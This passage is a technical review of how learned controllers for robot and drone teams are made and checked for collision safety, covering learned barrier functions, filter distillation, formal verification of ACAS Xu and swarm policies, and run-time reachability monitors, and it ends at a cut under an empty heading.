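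Robots also reached their goals less often in crowded tests. The researchers suggest this is because GCBF+ still relies for progress on the goal-seeking controller, which cannot resolve deadlocks.

They also flew small Crazyflie quadrotors. Six drones swapped places 32 times without a collision, and six drones succeeded in all 8 trials among large obstacles. A laptop calculated the commands using data from an external positioning system, and the program simulated the laser readings because the drones had no scanners. These flights show that a policy trained on simple motion equations can steer real drones, but they involved far fewer robots than the largest simulations.

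### The gap between the theorem and the trained network

The GCBF+ theorem assumes a barrier function that meets its conditions in every state. Training produces only a candidate, because the loss can reach zero on every sampled state while the conditions fail somewhere between the samples. A large team also passes through many states that never appeared in training.

The collisions in the large tests would not have happened if the barrier function had been valid and the robots had started inside its safe set and obeyed its conditions, so at least one of these premises must have failed. The theorem therefore explains why a policy trained on a small team might work on a large one, but it doesn't certify the trained network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and call a formal proof for the network difficult "if not impossible".

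Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, tested GCBF+ in three cramped scenes, each with four robots and four obstacles. In two scenes a robot got stuck, and in the third a robot hit an obstacle. The researchers attribute these failures to the fixed goal-seeking controller and to the program looking only one step ahead. Their own method learns an estimate of the long-run cost of reaching the goal and uses a multiplier to give safety more weight when neighbours come close. It completed all three scenes and did better than GCBF+ in simulations with 256 and 1,024 robots.

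Wang and colleagues chose these scenes to show their own method's advantage, so the results don't give a general failure rate for GCBF+. Their safety theorem also assumes that the barrier function is valid, which leaves the same gap.

### Learning without a known model

GCBF+ needs equations for the robots' motion and a controller that can already steer them to the goal. DGPPO, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs neither. It learns from simulator runs alone, which helps with tasks such as pushing an object, where contact forces make the equations awkward.

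DGPPO builds its barrier function from V, the worst constraint violation that will occur from a given state if the robots keep following the current policy. V is positive if the robots will enter a forbidden state and zero or negative if they never will, so its sign convention is the opposite of h's. As the robots move under this policy, the worst violation still ahead of them can never increase. If V starts at or below zero, it therefore stays there, which is what a barrier function has to ensure. The program can estimate V much as a critic estimates future reward.

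Training then reduces the task cost where the policy's actions satisfy the barrier condition and reduces the violation where they don't. The weight on correcting violations doubles halfway through training and again at three quarters. DGPPO counts only violations, so a safety margin in one state cannot offset a violation in another.

In simulations with three robots, DGPPO had a safety rate close to 100% on all seven tasks using the same settings, whereas the results of methods based on penalties and average constraints varied with the settings and the task. DGPPO also performed well with five and seven robots on one task. On another task, replacing the learned barrier function with a hand-written one cut the safety rate by about 15%.

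DGPPO has the same central limitation as GCBF+. Its safety guarantee holds if the barrier conditions hold in all states, which the researchers say is hard to achieve through learning. They have not yet considered random disturbances to the robots' motion, such as gusts.

### What happens when the filter comes off

A different approach keeps a trusted safety filter running during training and removes it afterwards. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, by Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, shows that the obvious version of this idea can fail badly.

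The researchers trained three simulated robots with a central filter, using soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm in which the actor learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly. No collisions occurred during training, but without the filter the robots collided in 98.3% of test episodes. They still reached every goal, because robots in these simulations can continue after a collision. The policy had learned to reach its goals but depended on the filter to avoid collisions.

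In the head-on example, with 1 m of spare distance and α = 1 per second, the filter limits each drone to 0.5 m/s. It cuts both drones to that speed whether they both propose 0.6 m/s or 1 m/s. The drones end up in the same place with the same reward, so the critic can't learn from these outcomes that the faster proposal is worse.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this effect action aliasing, in which the filter maps many unsafe actions to one safe action, so they all produce identical returns. Aliasing can hamper learning even when engineers intend to keep the filter, and *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it can stop learning altogether. Its remedy is a penalty that grows as a proposed action moves further from those the filter would leave unchanged, which gives the algorithm a direction in which to improve. The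 filter still protects the robots when learning fails, but if engineers remove it, the robots will carry out the unsafe actions their controllers propose.

The filter also keeps robots away from collisions during training, so the policy gets little training data from the states just before a collision. If the filter is then removed, the policy's small mistakes will lead robots into those states.

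Adding a penalty for actions that the filter has to correct did not solve the problem. In the same simulations, three acceleration-controlled robots trained with CBF-RL, an existing method that uses such a penalty, collided in 23% to 67% of episodes after the researchers removed the filter. With four obstacles, robots trained this way reached few goals even with the filter on. The penalty discouraged them from approaching anything, but they could not get through a crowded crossing without passing close to obstacles or other robots.

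### Copying the filter into the controller

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin addressed the two causes separately. To avoid action aliasing, they used implicit Q-learning, which learns only from actions the robots carried out. When a filter is in place, these are the actions after any correction by the filter. The policy imitates them, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected, and the critic never has to estimate the value of an unsafe proposal.

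To fill the hole in the data, they distilled the filter, which means that they trained the policy to copy its answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. The program creates 256 team states for each training update. About 40% are synthetic near-collisions, with robots within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or each other and heading towards it. The rest are recorded states, half of them with small random changes.
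2. A simple controller proposes an action for each robot that leads towards its goal and around obstacles.
3. The central filter corrects these proposals.
4. The policy receives only the local information each robot would have, and training reduces the squared difference between its action and the filter's.

No robot carries out any of these actions, so the policy can study near-collisions without risking one.

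The researchers then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table shows results for acceleration-controlled robots with local sensing and no filter. The researchers trained all the policies with three robots and did not retrain them for the sixteen-robot tests.

| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
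|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Soft actor-critic | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Soft actor-critic with distillation | 0% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 2.0% | 92.6% |

Most of the safety comes from distillation. Pure imitation was the safest in the larger team, but fewer robots arrived, and it cannot improve on the simple controller whose corrected actions it copies. A developer who tested only the original three-robot team would have preferred a less safe balance between imitation and reward. When the researchers cut the weight on distillation to a fifth of its usual value, the three robots reached more goals and still had no collisions, but the collision rate with sixteen robots rose from 7% to 36%.

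### How far a small error can take the robots

A copied filter is never exact, so the researchers asked how much harm its errors can do. Let ν be the largest amount by which the policy breaks the barrier condition, so that

dh/dt + αh ≥ −ν

When h falls to −ν/α, the term αh equals −ν and the inequality becomes dh/dt ≥ 0. From that point h cannot fall any further. Robots that start in the safe set therefore always satisfy

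h ≥ −ν/α

Errors don't add up over a long flight, because the further h drops below zero, the faster the barrier condition requires it to rise. The researchers prove the same bound for commands issued in steps, provided α times the step length is between 0 and 1.

If the required separation includes a margin, h can be negative without a collision. Suppose that α is 2 per second and the margin is 0.1 m. A violation of 0.2 m/s could use up the whole margin, since 0.2/2 = 0.1, but any smaller violation leaves some of it. The drones can therefore approach each other almost 0.2 m/s faster than the condition allows, at every moment, without touching.

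With local sensing, a drone can't copy the central filter perfectly, because the filter's output depends on what the drone's neighbour intends to do. The two drones are still safe if each takes half of the condition, as with the decentralised filters, and keeps its own violation below half the limit, or 0.1 m/s in this example. As with those filters, the guarantee doesn't cover a neighbour that ignores its half.

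The bound requires the violation to stay small in every state the robots visit, while training makes the error small only on average over the sampled states. To connect the two, the researchers derive a limit on the probability that a given pair of robots, or a robot and an obstacle, is in collision at any one step:

probability ≤ C × (average of ν²) / (α × margin)²

In this formula, ν is the violation in each state, and the average is over the states used for distillation. The coverage constant C limits how much more often the deployed robots visit any group of states than the distillation procedure samples it. If the robots regularly enter situations that the procedure never generates, no finite C exists and the formula gives no guarantee.

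Even with good coverage, the limit weakens over time. With the same α and margin, a typical (root-mean-square) violation of 0.02 m/s and C = 1, the probability is at most 0.0004/0.04, or 1% per step. The limit for a whole flight is that figure times the number of steps, so at 20 steps per second it reaches 100% after five seconds and is no longer informative. For one policy trained with five velocity-controlled robots, the researchers measured a typical violation of 0.05 m/s on the distillation states. The policy had collisions in 0.7% of episodes, far below the limit given by the formula.

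Coverage also gets worse as the team grows. When that policy controlled sixteen robots, the typical violation in the states they visited was 0.17 m/s, more than three times that in the distillation states, and 16.3% of episodes had a collision. All 724 collisions the researchers recorded among velocity-controlled robots followed a build-up of violations large enough to use up the margin, as the theorem requires.

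For robots controlled by acceleration commands, the bound has an extra term for the error caused by sending commands in steps rather than continuously. In a deliberately awkward sideways approach, this error alone used up 0.08 to 0.10 m of a 0.1 m margin. The researchers therefore rely on tests as evidence that these robots are safe.

### Results in simulation and in flight

With local sensing, the distilled policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, which covered velocity-controlled and acceleration-controlled robots in three settings. One setting had a single robot, so 1,200 of the episodes tested whether robots could avoid each other. The policies could still have a low collision rate that these episodes did not reveal.

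Policies that received information about the whole scene did worse in the hardest setting, with three robots and four obstacles. They collided with obstacles in 7% to 8% of episodes because they cut through narrow gaps. The local policies waited instead, and about 5% of the robots did not reach their goals. The filter itself did no better at reaching goals, so the crowded layout probably caused most of these failures.

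The researchers also tested the three-robot policies on larger teams without retraining (zero-shot transfer). Teams of up to eight had no collisions. When starts and goals were random, collisions occurred in fewer than 1% of episodes with up to sixteen robots and in 3.3% with twenty. Each robot took 0.6 milliseconds to calculate an action at every team size. All of these robots commanded acceleration, so the exact bound does not cover them.

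In 17 of the 18 filter-free flights with real drones, every drone reached its goal without contact. Two of these were five-drone crossings much like the running example, with each drone starting on a circle and heading for the opposite side. In the closest pass during the successful flights, the drones' centres were 0.18 m apart. Their propellers touch when the centres are 0.13 m apart.

In the remaining flight, two drones touched in a narrow opening between obstacles. They were accurately following commands that brought them together. A filter could have checked those commands before the drones carried them out.

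The flights were also easier than independent operation. The drones relied on motion capture and a ground computer, and they flew a scaled-down course at reduced speed. Eight of the 18 flights used information about the whole scene, and three of those had virtual obstacles. The researchers plan to replace motion capture with onboard sensors. They also want each robot to monitor its share of the violation during flight, and to use those readings to decide where the policy needs more distillation.

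## Can a learned multi-robot controller be proved safe before deployment?

The GCBF+ theorem guarantees safety only if the learned barrier function meets its conditions in every state, and training can check only a sample of states. Researchers use formal verification to try to prove that such conditions hold in every state, and they have succeeded for small networks and simple models of motion. For robot teams, two recent projects prove properties of a simplified copy of the learned system, so the value of each proof depends on how closely the copy matches the original.

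### The network alone and the network in flight

Some proofs cover only the network, showing that no input in a stated set can produce a forbidden output. For one of the five drones, the set might contain every scanner reading that an obstacle straight ahead could cause, allowing for sensor noise, and the forbidden output would be "fly forward". Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and consider its tools the most mature in the field. Each proof covers a single decision, not what happens afterwards.

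Other proofs cover the network and the moving robot as a closed loop, in which the network chooses an action, the robot moves, and its new position determines the network's next input. A successful proof shows that no run from a stated set of starting positions leads to a collision. The operator of the five-drone crossing would want this kind of proof, but it requires a model of how the drones move in addition to the network itself.

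### Constraint solving and bounds

Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once an analyst fixes which units output zero, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to analyse.

A constraint solver uses this structure to search for a counterexample. It writes the network as equations and inequalities, adds the condition that the output is a forbidden one, and looks for an input that satisfies them all. If the solver finds one, engineers can replay it to see what went wrong. If the solver shows that none exists, it has proved the property. The search is difficult because a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units. Solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but the problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the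 time needed grows exponentially with network size.

Abstract interpretation gives up exactness for speed. It passes a range of inputs through the network, layer by layer, and calculates a range that contains every possible output. For example, suppose a tiny network turns a drone's spare distance x, in metres, into an approach speed a − b, where a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 0.5). For x between 0 and 1, the speed never exceeds 0.5 m/s. Simple interval arithmetic puts a between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5, but doesn't track that both depend on the same x. Its upper bound on the speed is therefore 1 m/s, twice the true maximum.

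If the program splits the range of x into ten equal pieces and analyses each one separately, the upper limit falls to 0.6 m/s. Engineers can rely on that limit because the calculated range always contains the true one, but a failure to prove a property may be a false alarm. In Marzari and colleagues' comparison on small reinforcement learning policies, methods that calculate bounds outpaced exact solvers as the number of properties grew, although splitting can also take exponential time in the worst case.

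### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of this research used the same example, a set of neural networks for ACAS Xu. This system advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the original design relied on lookup tables of more than 2 GB, too large for older aircraft computers. Networks trained to approximate the tables need about 3 MB.

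*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes the system's 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units and receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. The system advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

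*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs about one of these networks. The researchers used Reluplex, an early constraint solver for neural networks, to examine the inputs region by region. They proved that the network always gives the same advice within each of 125 regions, and that it never gives certain wrong advice in another 52.

Other checks found faults. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks break a standard test property, which states that "clear of conflict" must never receive the highest score when the intruder is distant and much slower. In these networks, the lowest score marks the best option and the highest marks the worst. The paper's method counts the failures, which shows whether they are rare or common, as a solver that answers only yes or no would not. For one network, it proved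 that at least 2.35% of the inputs covered by the property break it.

### Following the aircraft through time

Even a network that passed every such check could let two aircraft collide, because the system issues new advice every second and the outcome depends on how the aircraft respond. Closed-loop reachability analysis accounts for how the aircraft move. A program takes a set of initial states and bounds the network's outputs over that set. It then uses the equations of motion to calculate a set containing every state the aircraft could be in one step later, and repeats the process. If none of these sets includes a collision, the system is safe for the period covered.

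Each calculated set is usually slightly too large, and the excess accumulates. Suppose the calculation for the five-drone crossing added 1 cm at every step and the drones took 20 steps per second. After five seconds, the calculated positions would extend a metre too far, and the sets for two drones could overlap even though the drones never meet. Starting from smaller sets reduces the excess but multiplies the computation. Robots can also calculate reachable sets in flight, where they need to look only a short way ahead.

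*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used reachability analysis to verify two simplified open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran note that one proof for the simpler horizontal system took 227 processor-hours, even with both aircraft flying at fixed speeds.

Bak and Tran tried to verify all 45 networks at every permitted speed by working backwards from collisions. They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before passing it to the networks, so their program only had to check a finite list of inputs. The program began with 1.27 million small sets of states that together covered every near collision, meaning less than 500 feet of horizontal distance and no vertical separation. For each set, it calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and kept the states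 in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. If repeating this step led back beyond 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system starts to operate, the program had found an encounter that the system fails to resolve.

The assumptions favoured the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. The program still found failures, usually within a minute, and Bak and Tran also saw near collisions when they replayed these failures on the original networks without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger.

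The proof succeeded when Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. It required 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. The proof applies to the version with rounded inputs, and Bak and Tran caution that it doesn't prove that the original networks are safe. They found a near collision when using the original networks at 964 feet per second, just below the proven range.

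Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. When the aircraft's vertical separation was changing, batches of 1.5 million random encounters contained an average of 0.07 failures each, so most would have contained none. The networks were an early prototype, so these failures don't show how later versions of ACAS Xu behave.

This success is hard to extend to a swarm because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the size of the team. The rounded state for two aircraft has five numbers, while the same kind of description for five drones at one height has 17.

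### Policies with memory, teammates and cameras

The ACAS Xu networks are also simpler than many robot policies. They take exact numbers as input, use no history beyond the previous advisory, and handle one intruder at a time.

Many team policies need more memory, because a robot that sees only part of the scene can use earlier observations to infer the rest. A recurrent network stores this memory as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates it at every step. A verifier has to consider the set of all hidden states that a real flight could produce. Marzari and colleagues say that computing this set exactly is intractable. If the verifier uses a larger set, it may report failures that depend on hidden states no flight could produce. Existing methods either reduce the memory to a finite number of states or assume that the environment's dynamics are known, and both may scale poorly.

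For cooperative teams with decentralised execution, Marzari and colleagues define a team as unsafe if any one robot can choose an unsafe action given a possible memory. This lets engineers check the robots separately and in parallel. However, the five drones that all stop to give way might each pass such a check and still deadlock. Robots may also have learned coordination that is encoded in their hidden states, and how to account for it is an open question. Controllers built on transformers pose another problem because their attention layers lack the piecewise linear structure that many verifiers use.

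Controllers that use camera images are even harder to verify, because verification requires a model of every image the camera could produce. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, analyse a simulated vehicle that must brake before reaching a stationary obstacle. They replace the camera with a network that generates 32-by-32-pixel images, and divide the vehicle's possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

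With greyscale images, they settled every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in 3,464. This took 1,043 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor. With colour images, they settled more than 80% of the cells in 550 hours, and had not yet analysed most of the rest. The guarantee holds for the generated images, and no formal result connects these to images from a real camera.

In about ten hours of computing, the researchers verified 120 cells with a convolutional vision network but only 10 with a larger attention-based one. The attention-based network, however, estimated distances more than twice as accurately.

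All of this effort went into one vehicle and one obstacle. Current tools can be inadequate for verifying even a single small drone. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) tried to verify that a centimetre-scale glider would stay close to a target path. They found that the glider's complex motion and shortcomings in both of the tools they used limited their results.

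### Checking a learned barrier function

In *Learning Verified Safe Neural Network Controllers for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) bring verification into the training of a drone team. Like Qin and colleagues, they train a policy network together with a barrier network. They then use Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, to look for states in which the barrier network's output is wrong.

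Marabou can't analyse every kind of layer and is slow on large networks, so the researchers first train a smaller network to copy the barrier network. Marabou then checks the sign of the copy's output, h, which should be negative in every dangerous state and non-negative in every starting state and in every state at least a specified margin from danger.

When a check fails, Marabou returns the states that caused the failure. The program labels each state with a fixed positive value if it should count as safe or a fixed negative value if it is dangerous, then retrains the original barrier network on these examples. This can repeat for several rounds.

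In simulations of 32 drones among random obstacles, the safety rate, which is the average share of time that drones spend outside dangerous states, was 99% with retraining on the counterexamples and 90% without it. After five rounds with the same settings, the safety rate was 99.8% with counterexamples from Marabou and 96.8% with those found by random sampling.

All the drones share one barrier network, which receives a drone's position and a grid showing which nearby cells are occupied. The formal check therefore covers one drone's surroundings and doesn't involve team size. The results for whole teams come from simulation, in which the researchers trained with 8 drones and tested with 4 to 1,024.

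Marabou also does not check the policy or the condition it must satisfy, dh/dt + αh ≥ 0, which links the barrier function to the drones' motion. A barrier function could therefore classify every state correctly while the policy flew a drone from a safe state into a dangerous one. The barrier network also receives positions but not speeds, although the drones are controlled through acceleration. It gives the same value for two drones just outside the danger distance whether they are hovering or closing too fast to stop.

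The copy was not very accurate either. The researchers compared it with the original network in 100 random states, checking whether each network violated the safety conditions. The best copy had an F1 score of 0.69, where 1 would mean that both networks failed in exactly the same states. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that copying the network loses some rigour and could weaken the safety guarantee. Their results support the claim that a verifier finds useful training examples more strongly than the claim that the trained team is safe.

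### Turning policies into decision trees

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copy the learned policy into a decision tree and calculate collision probabilities for a whole team. In their main test, five drones have 200 steps to reach three fixed targets on a 20-by-20 grid. At each step, a drone stays in place or moves one cell, and it can send one of 128 messages to drones within eight cells.

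They analyse the policies with model checking. As Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a model checker explores every possible execution of a discrete model, and either confirms that the model meets a specification or produces a run that breaks it. The version used here calculates the probability of each outcome. A neural network isn't a discrete model of this kind, so Farooq and Iqbal convert it in three steps:

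1. They describe each situation with 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received.
2. They train a decision tree for each drone on 100,000 of the neural policy's decisions. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. The trees have about 1,800 tests each, and on 20,000 new decisions they chose the same action as the neural policy 97.9% of the time.
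3. They translate each tree into a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of moving from each state to the next. A drone in this model usually takes the tree's chosen action. It sometimes takes a random one instead, to allow for cases in which the tree and the neural policy disagree.

Without the features, trees trained on the drones' raw observations agreed with the neural policies only 78.2% of the time. The form of the messages also helped. Trees agreed only 84.7% and 86.3% of the time with two other kinds of policy, whose messages were lists of continuous numbers, even though drones using those policies completed the task about as often. An engineer who plans to verify a policy can therefore make verification easier by choosing a suitable design before training.

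The five-drone team met 16 of the 18 requirements. The table shows the five safety requirements and the two it did not meet, with simulation results for the original neural policies where the paper reports them.

| Requirement | Required probability | Tree model | Neural policies in simulation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the permitted area | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
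| Always keeping the minimum separation | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Deadlock | At most 2% | 0.8% | Not given |
| Staying in contact throughout | At least 90% | 94.3% | Not given |
| Reaching all targets in time (failed) | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Taking on different roles (failed) | At least 75% | 68.8% | Not given |

### Adding up the pairs

A joint model of five drones would have too many states to check, so Farooq and Iqbal run the model checker on two drones at a time. Each two-drone model has about 160,000 reachable states. They represent the other drones statistically, using 1,000 recorded runs to estimate how a drone tends to move given its location, the number of drones nearby and how far away they are.

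They then combine the pairs with the union bound:

P(any collision) ≤ sum of P(i and j collide) over every pair i, j

Five drones form 10 pairs, so if each pair had a 0.03% chance of colliding, the chance of any collision would be at most 0.3%. This bound doesn't assume that the pairs are independent. Adding the 10 chances counts a run twice if two pairs collide in it, so the sum may be too high but can't be too low.

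The bound was close to the true value for small teams. For three drones, where a joint model was still manageable, the bound was 0.12% and the joint model gave 0.10%. For seven drones, which form 21 pairs, the bound was 0.41%, compared with 0.38% in simulation. The calculation took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

The bound adds up the risk from every pair of drones, so a large enough team exceeds the 1% limit even if each pair is as safe as before. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and at 0.03% each the bound is 1.35%. Farooq and Iqbal suggest checking groups of nearby drones together, so that there are fewer risks to add.

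### Does the proof apply to the neural policies?

The union bound is a theorem, but the limit it gives is correct only if the pairwise probabilities are correct. Those probabilities come from a model of the trees combined with statistical estimates of the other drones. Farooq and Iqbal state that they verify an abstraction of the neural policies and don't claim that its results are provably conservative.

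They do derive a worst-case limit on the difference between a tree and its neural policy. If the two disagree on a fraction ε of decisions and a run lasts H steps, then

collision probability with the neural policy ≤ collision probability with the tree + H × ε

The reasoning is that every disagreement between the tree and the policy might cause a collision. With the paper's figures, the limit is 0.3% + 200 × 2.1%, or 420.3%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so the formula gives no information, and Farooq and Iqbal call it "vacuous". For the limit to fall below 1%, the tree and the policy would have to disagree on less than 0.0035% of decisions, which is less than one of the 20,000 decisions used to test the trees.

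The evidence that the neural policies are safe therefore comes from simulation. Farooq and Iqbal ran the original policies for 10,000 episodes and measured a collision probability of 0.2%. They found that only 7% of the disagreements between the trees and the policies occurred within two cells of another drone, which helps explain why the collision results were so similar. The paper describes the differences in the safety results as within their 95% confidence intervals, but each of the three differences it lists is slightly or clearly larger than the margin beside it, and all three favor the neural policies.

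This is useful evidence, but the simulation would support the 0.2% figure without any formal proof. The tree model is still useful because engineers can read the tests that lead to a risky action and rerun the calculation for different starting positions.

Farooq and Iqbal make a mistake in accounting for errors in the neighbour model. They estimate that each pair's collision probability could be wrong by 0.08 percentage points. For seven drones, they multiply this by 21 pairs to get a worst-case error of 1.68 points, and write that the total would remain well below the 1% limit. But the error alone exceeds the limit, and adding it to the estimate of 0.41% gives 2.09%. The same method gives 1.1% for five drones (0.3% plus 0.8 points), which is also over the limit.

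The true error may be much smaller than 0.08. The researchers got that figure by halving the data behind the neighbour model and measuring how much the collision result changed. It is larger than any of the pair probabilities for seven drones, which range from 0.008% to 0.042%. This kind of test doesn't establish a maximum error, so the paper has no proven limit to use instead.

The 1% limit is also best read as Farooq and Iqbal's own choice. They write that the US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular AC 90-48 specifies a probability below 1% for loss of separation in drone operations, but the 2022 edition, *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), contains no such figure. It gives pilots non-binding advice on how to see and avoid other aircraft, and its advice on drones is to stay vigilant. Even at 0.3%, an operator who flew 1,000 such missions could expect a collision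 in about three of them.

The result also applies only to a simplified model. The drones start at random positions spread evenly over the grid, and Farooq and Iqbal note that clustered starts could give different results. The formula counts a collision only when two drones occupy the same cell at the same step, so it misses two neighbours that fly at each other and swap cells. The minimum-separation requirement may catch such cases. Modelling real drones would require a finer grid and the drones' speeds, which the researchers expect to multiply the number of states by 10 to 100.

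### A stronger version of the proof

Farooq and Iqbal propose replacing the single probabilities in the neighbour model with ranges. If a drone moved left in 20 of 100 recorded cases, the current model uses a probability of 20%. An interval Markov chain would use a range around 20% to account for the limited data, and the model checker would use the most dangerous value in each range. They estimate that this would raise the collision bound for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%, still below their limit, and make the calculation two to three times slower.

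This would improve the model by allowing for uncertainty in its data. However, each range would still be a 99% confidence interval, with up to a 1% chance of missing the true value. According to the paper, 44 kinds of situation occurred in the recorded runs. With one range for each and independent errors, the chance that at least one range is wrong could reach 36%. A guarantee for the whole model would need wider ranges, which would raise the collision bound further.

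The proposal also keeps the decision trees, so estimates of how they differ from the neural policies would still depend on simulation. Flying the trees themselves would avoid this problem because the proof would then describe the controller in use, but the team would complete its task less often. For the neural policies, Farooq and Iqbal recommend combining the proof with monitoring during flight, when conditions may differ from those in the model.

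## Can robots check for coming collisions while they operate?

A check made in the air needs a smaller reachability calculation than a proof made before deployment, because it has to cover only the next few seconds from where the drones are now, rather than every flight a team might make. The calculation is small enough for a drone's own computer to repeat throughout the flight. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) reports an outdoor test of such a check on eight drones. When a deliberately bad command sent drones to the same point, the check stopped them. The calculation took milliseconds, and the main weakness was the radio link.

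### Exchanging boxes

Every half second, each drone calculates a box (a range of positions in each direction) that should contain it for the next 4 seconds. The calculation starts from the drone's measured position and motion, and allows for errors of 1.5 m in position and 1.5 m/s in velocity. The drone then broadcasts the box to the rest of the swarm.

When a drone receives a box, it checks that the box has not expired and then compares it with its own. If the two boxes do not overlap, the two drones are clear of each other until the received box expires. If they overlap, the drone brakes to a hover and waits for an all-clear from the ground station. In the five-drone crossing, the boxes would extend ahead of the drones and meet in the middle several seconds before the drones did.

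*Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) presents the method and tests it in simulation with eight quadcopters and boxes that cover 2 seconds. The paper proves that two drones whose boxes stay far enough apart cannot collide before the boxes expire. The proof assumes that each box contains every path its drone could take and that the drones' clocks agree to within a known error. In one logged exchange, a drone checked a neighbour's box 1.651 seconds before it expired. After subtracting 3 milliseconds for each drone's clock, the check guaranteed no collision between the two for 1.645 seconds. Overlapping boxes do not show whether the drones will collide, and the program labels this case "uncertain".

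### Tight boxes take longer to compute

The drones calculate their boxes by face-lifting, which pushes the faces of a box outwards in time steps. For each face, the program finds the highest speed the drone could have in that direction during the step. It then moves the face out by that speed multiplied by the length of the step, and repeats this until the steps cover the whole period.

A drone flying at 2 m/s and accelerating at 1 m/s² will travel 16 m in 4 seconds. If the program takes a single 4-second step, it has to use the final speed of 6 m/s throughout, so it moves the front face 24 m. With two steps the face moves 20 m, and with four it moves 18 m. Each halving of the step halves the excess over 16 m but doubles the number of steps.

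This suits a computer with a deadline, because the program starts with one 4-second step, which gives a crude but usable box, and then repeats the calculation with shorter steps while time remains. Phillips and colleagues show two drones whose boxes overlapped after 1 millisecond of computing but not after 50 milliseconds, with the same positions and speeds. They chose a limit of 5 milliseconds because, after about 4 milliseconds, further passes shrank the box by less than the 1.5 m position error.

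In the first round of flights, the calculation exceeded that limit, taking up to 16 milliseconds. The program had been starting another pass whenever any time remained, and each pass nearly doubled the total time. Phillips and colleagues fitted a curve to the measured times so that the program could predict whether the next pass would finish in time. In the second round, the slowest calculation on any drone took 5.3 milliseconds.

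### Monitoring a controller without looking inside it

Like other forms of run-time assurance, this monitor does not depend on how engineers made the controller. But Phillips and colleagues did not test it with a learned controller. Their drones flew a simple programmed mission, tracking a target on the ground.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, tested a learned controller on simulated and real one-tenth-scale cars. They trained a network to steer from camera images by imitating a path-following controller. A face-lifting monitor projected each command 1 second ahead and switched to a fallback controller if the boxes containing the car's possible positions met an obstacle, a wall or another car's boxes. They also monitored the path-following controller itself and one that steers towards the widest gap. The table totals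 their one-minute simulated runs across different speeds and levels of traffic.

| Controller | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, monitor on |
|---|---:|---:|
| Path following | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Vision network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap following | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The monitor prevented most of the network's collisions. Musau and colleagues write that collisions also fell for the gap-following controller, but by their own figures they rose. With the monitor on, that controller had 10 collisions, all at the lowest speed in the lighter traffic, where it had none with the monitor off.

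They had not verified the fallback, a slower version of the gap-following controller, and they acknowledge that it is imperfect. A monitor can correctly predict a collision and still switch to a fallback that hits the wall. In later experiments, looking further ahead eliminated the collisions, but the fallback was then in control much more of the time.

*A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability* (Llanes and Coogan) presents open-source software that supervises a drone in a similar way. It combines barrier functions with reachable sets and works with a learned or human controller.

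The controller still matters in one respect, because it can change its command straight after a box is broadcast. Musau and colleagues calculate the boxes as if the car will keep its present command, and the drones' boxes extend their current motion in much the same way. If a hovering drone broadcasts a box that allows for 1.5 m of position error and 1.5 m/s of velocity error, then accelerates at 3 m/s², it will leave that box after about 1.6 seconds. The next broadcast would normally correct this, but a neighbour that misses it will keep using the old box. Policies that change their commands abruptly would cause more of these cases than the steady tracking mission did.

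### The outdoor flights

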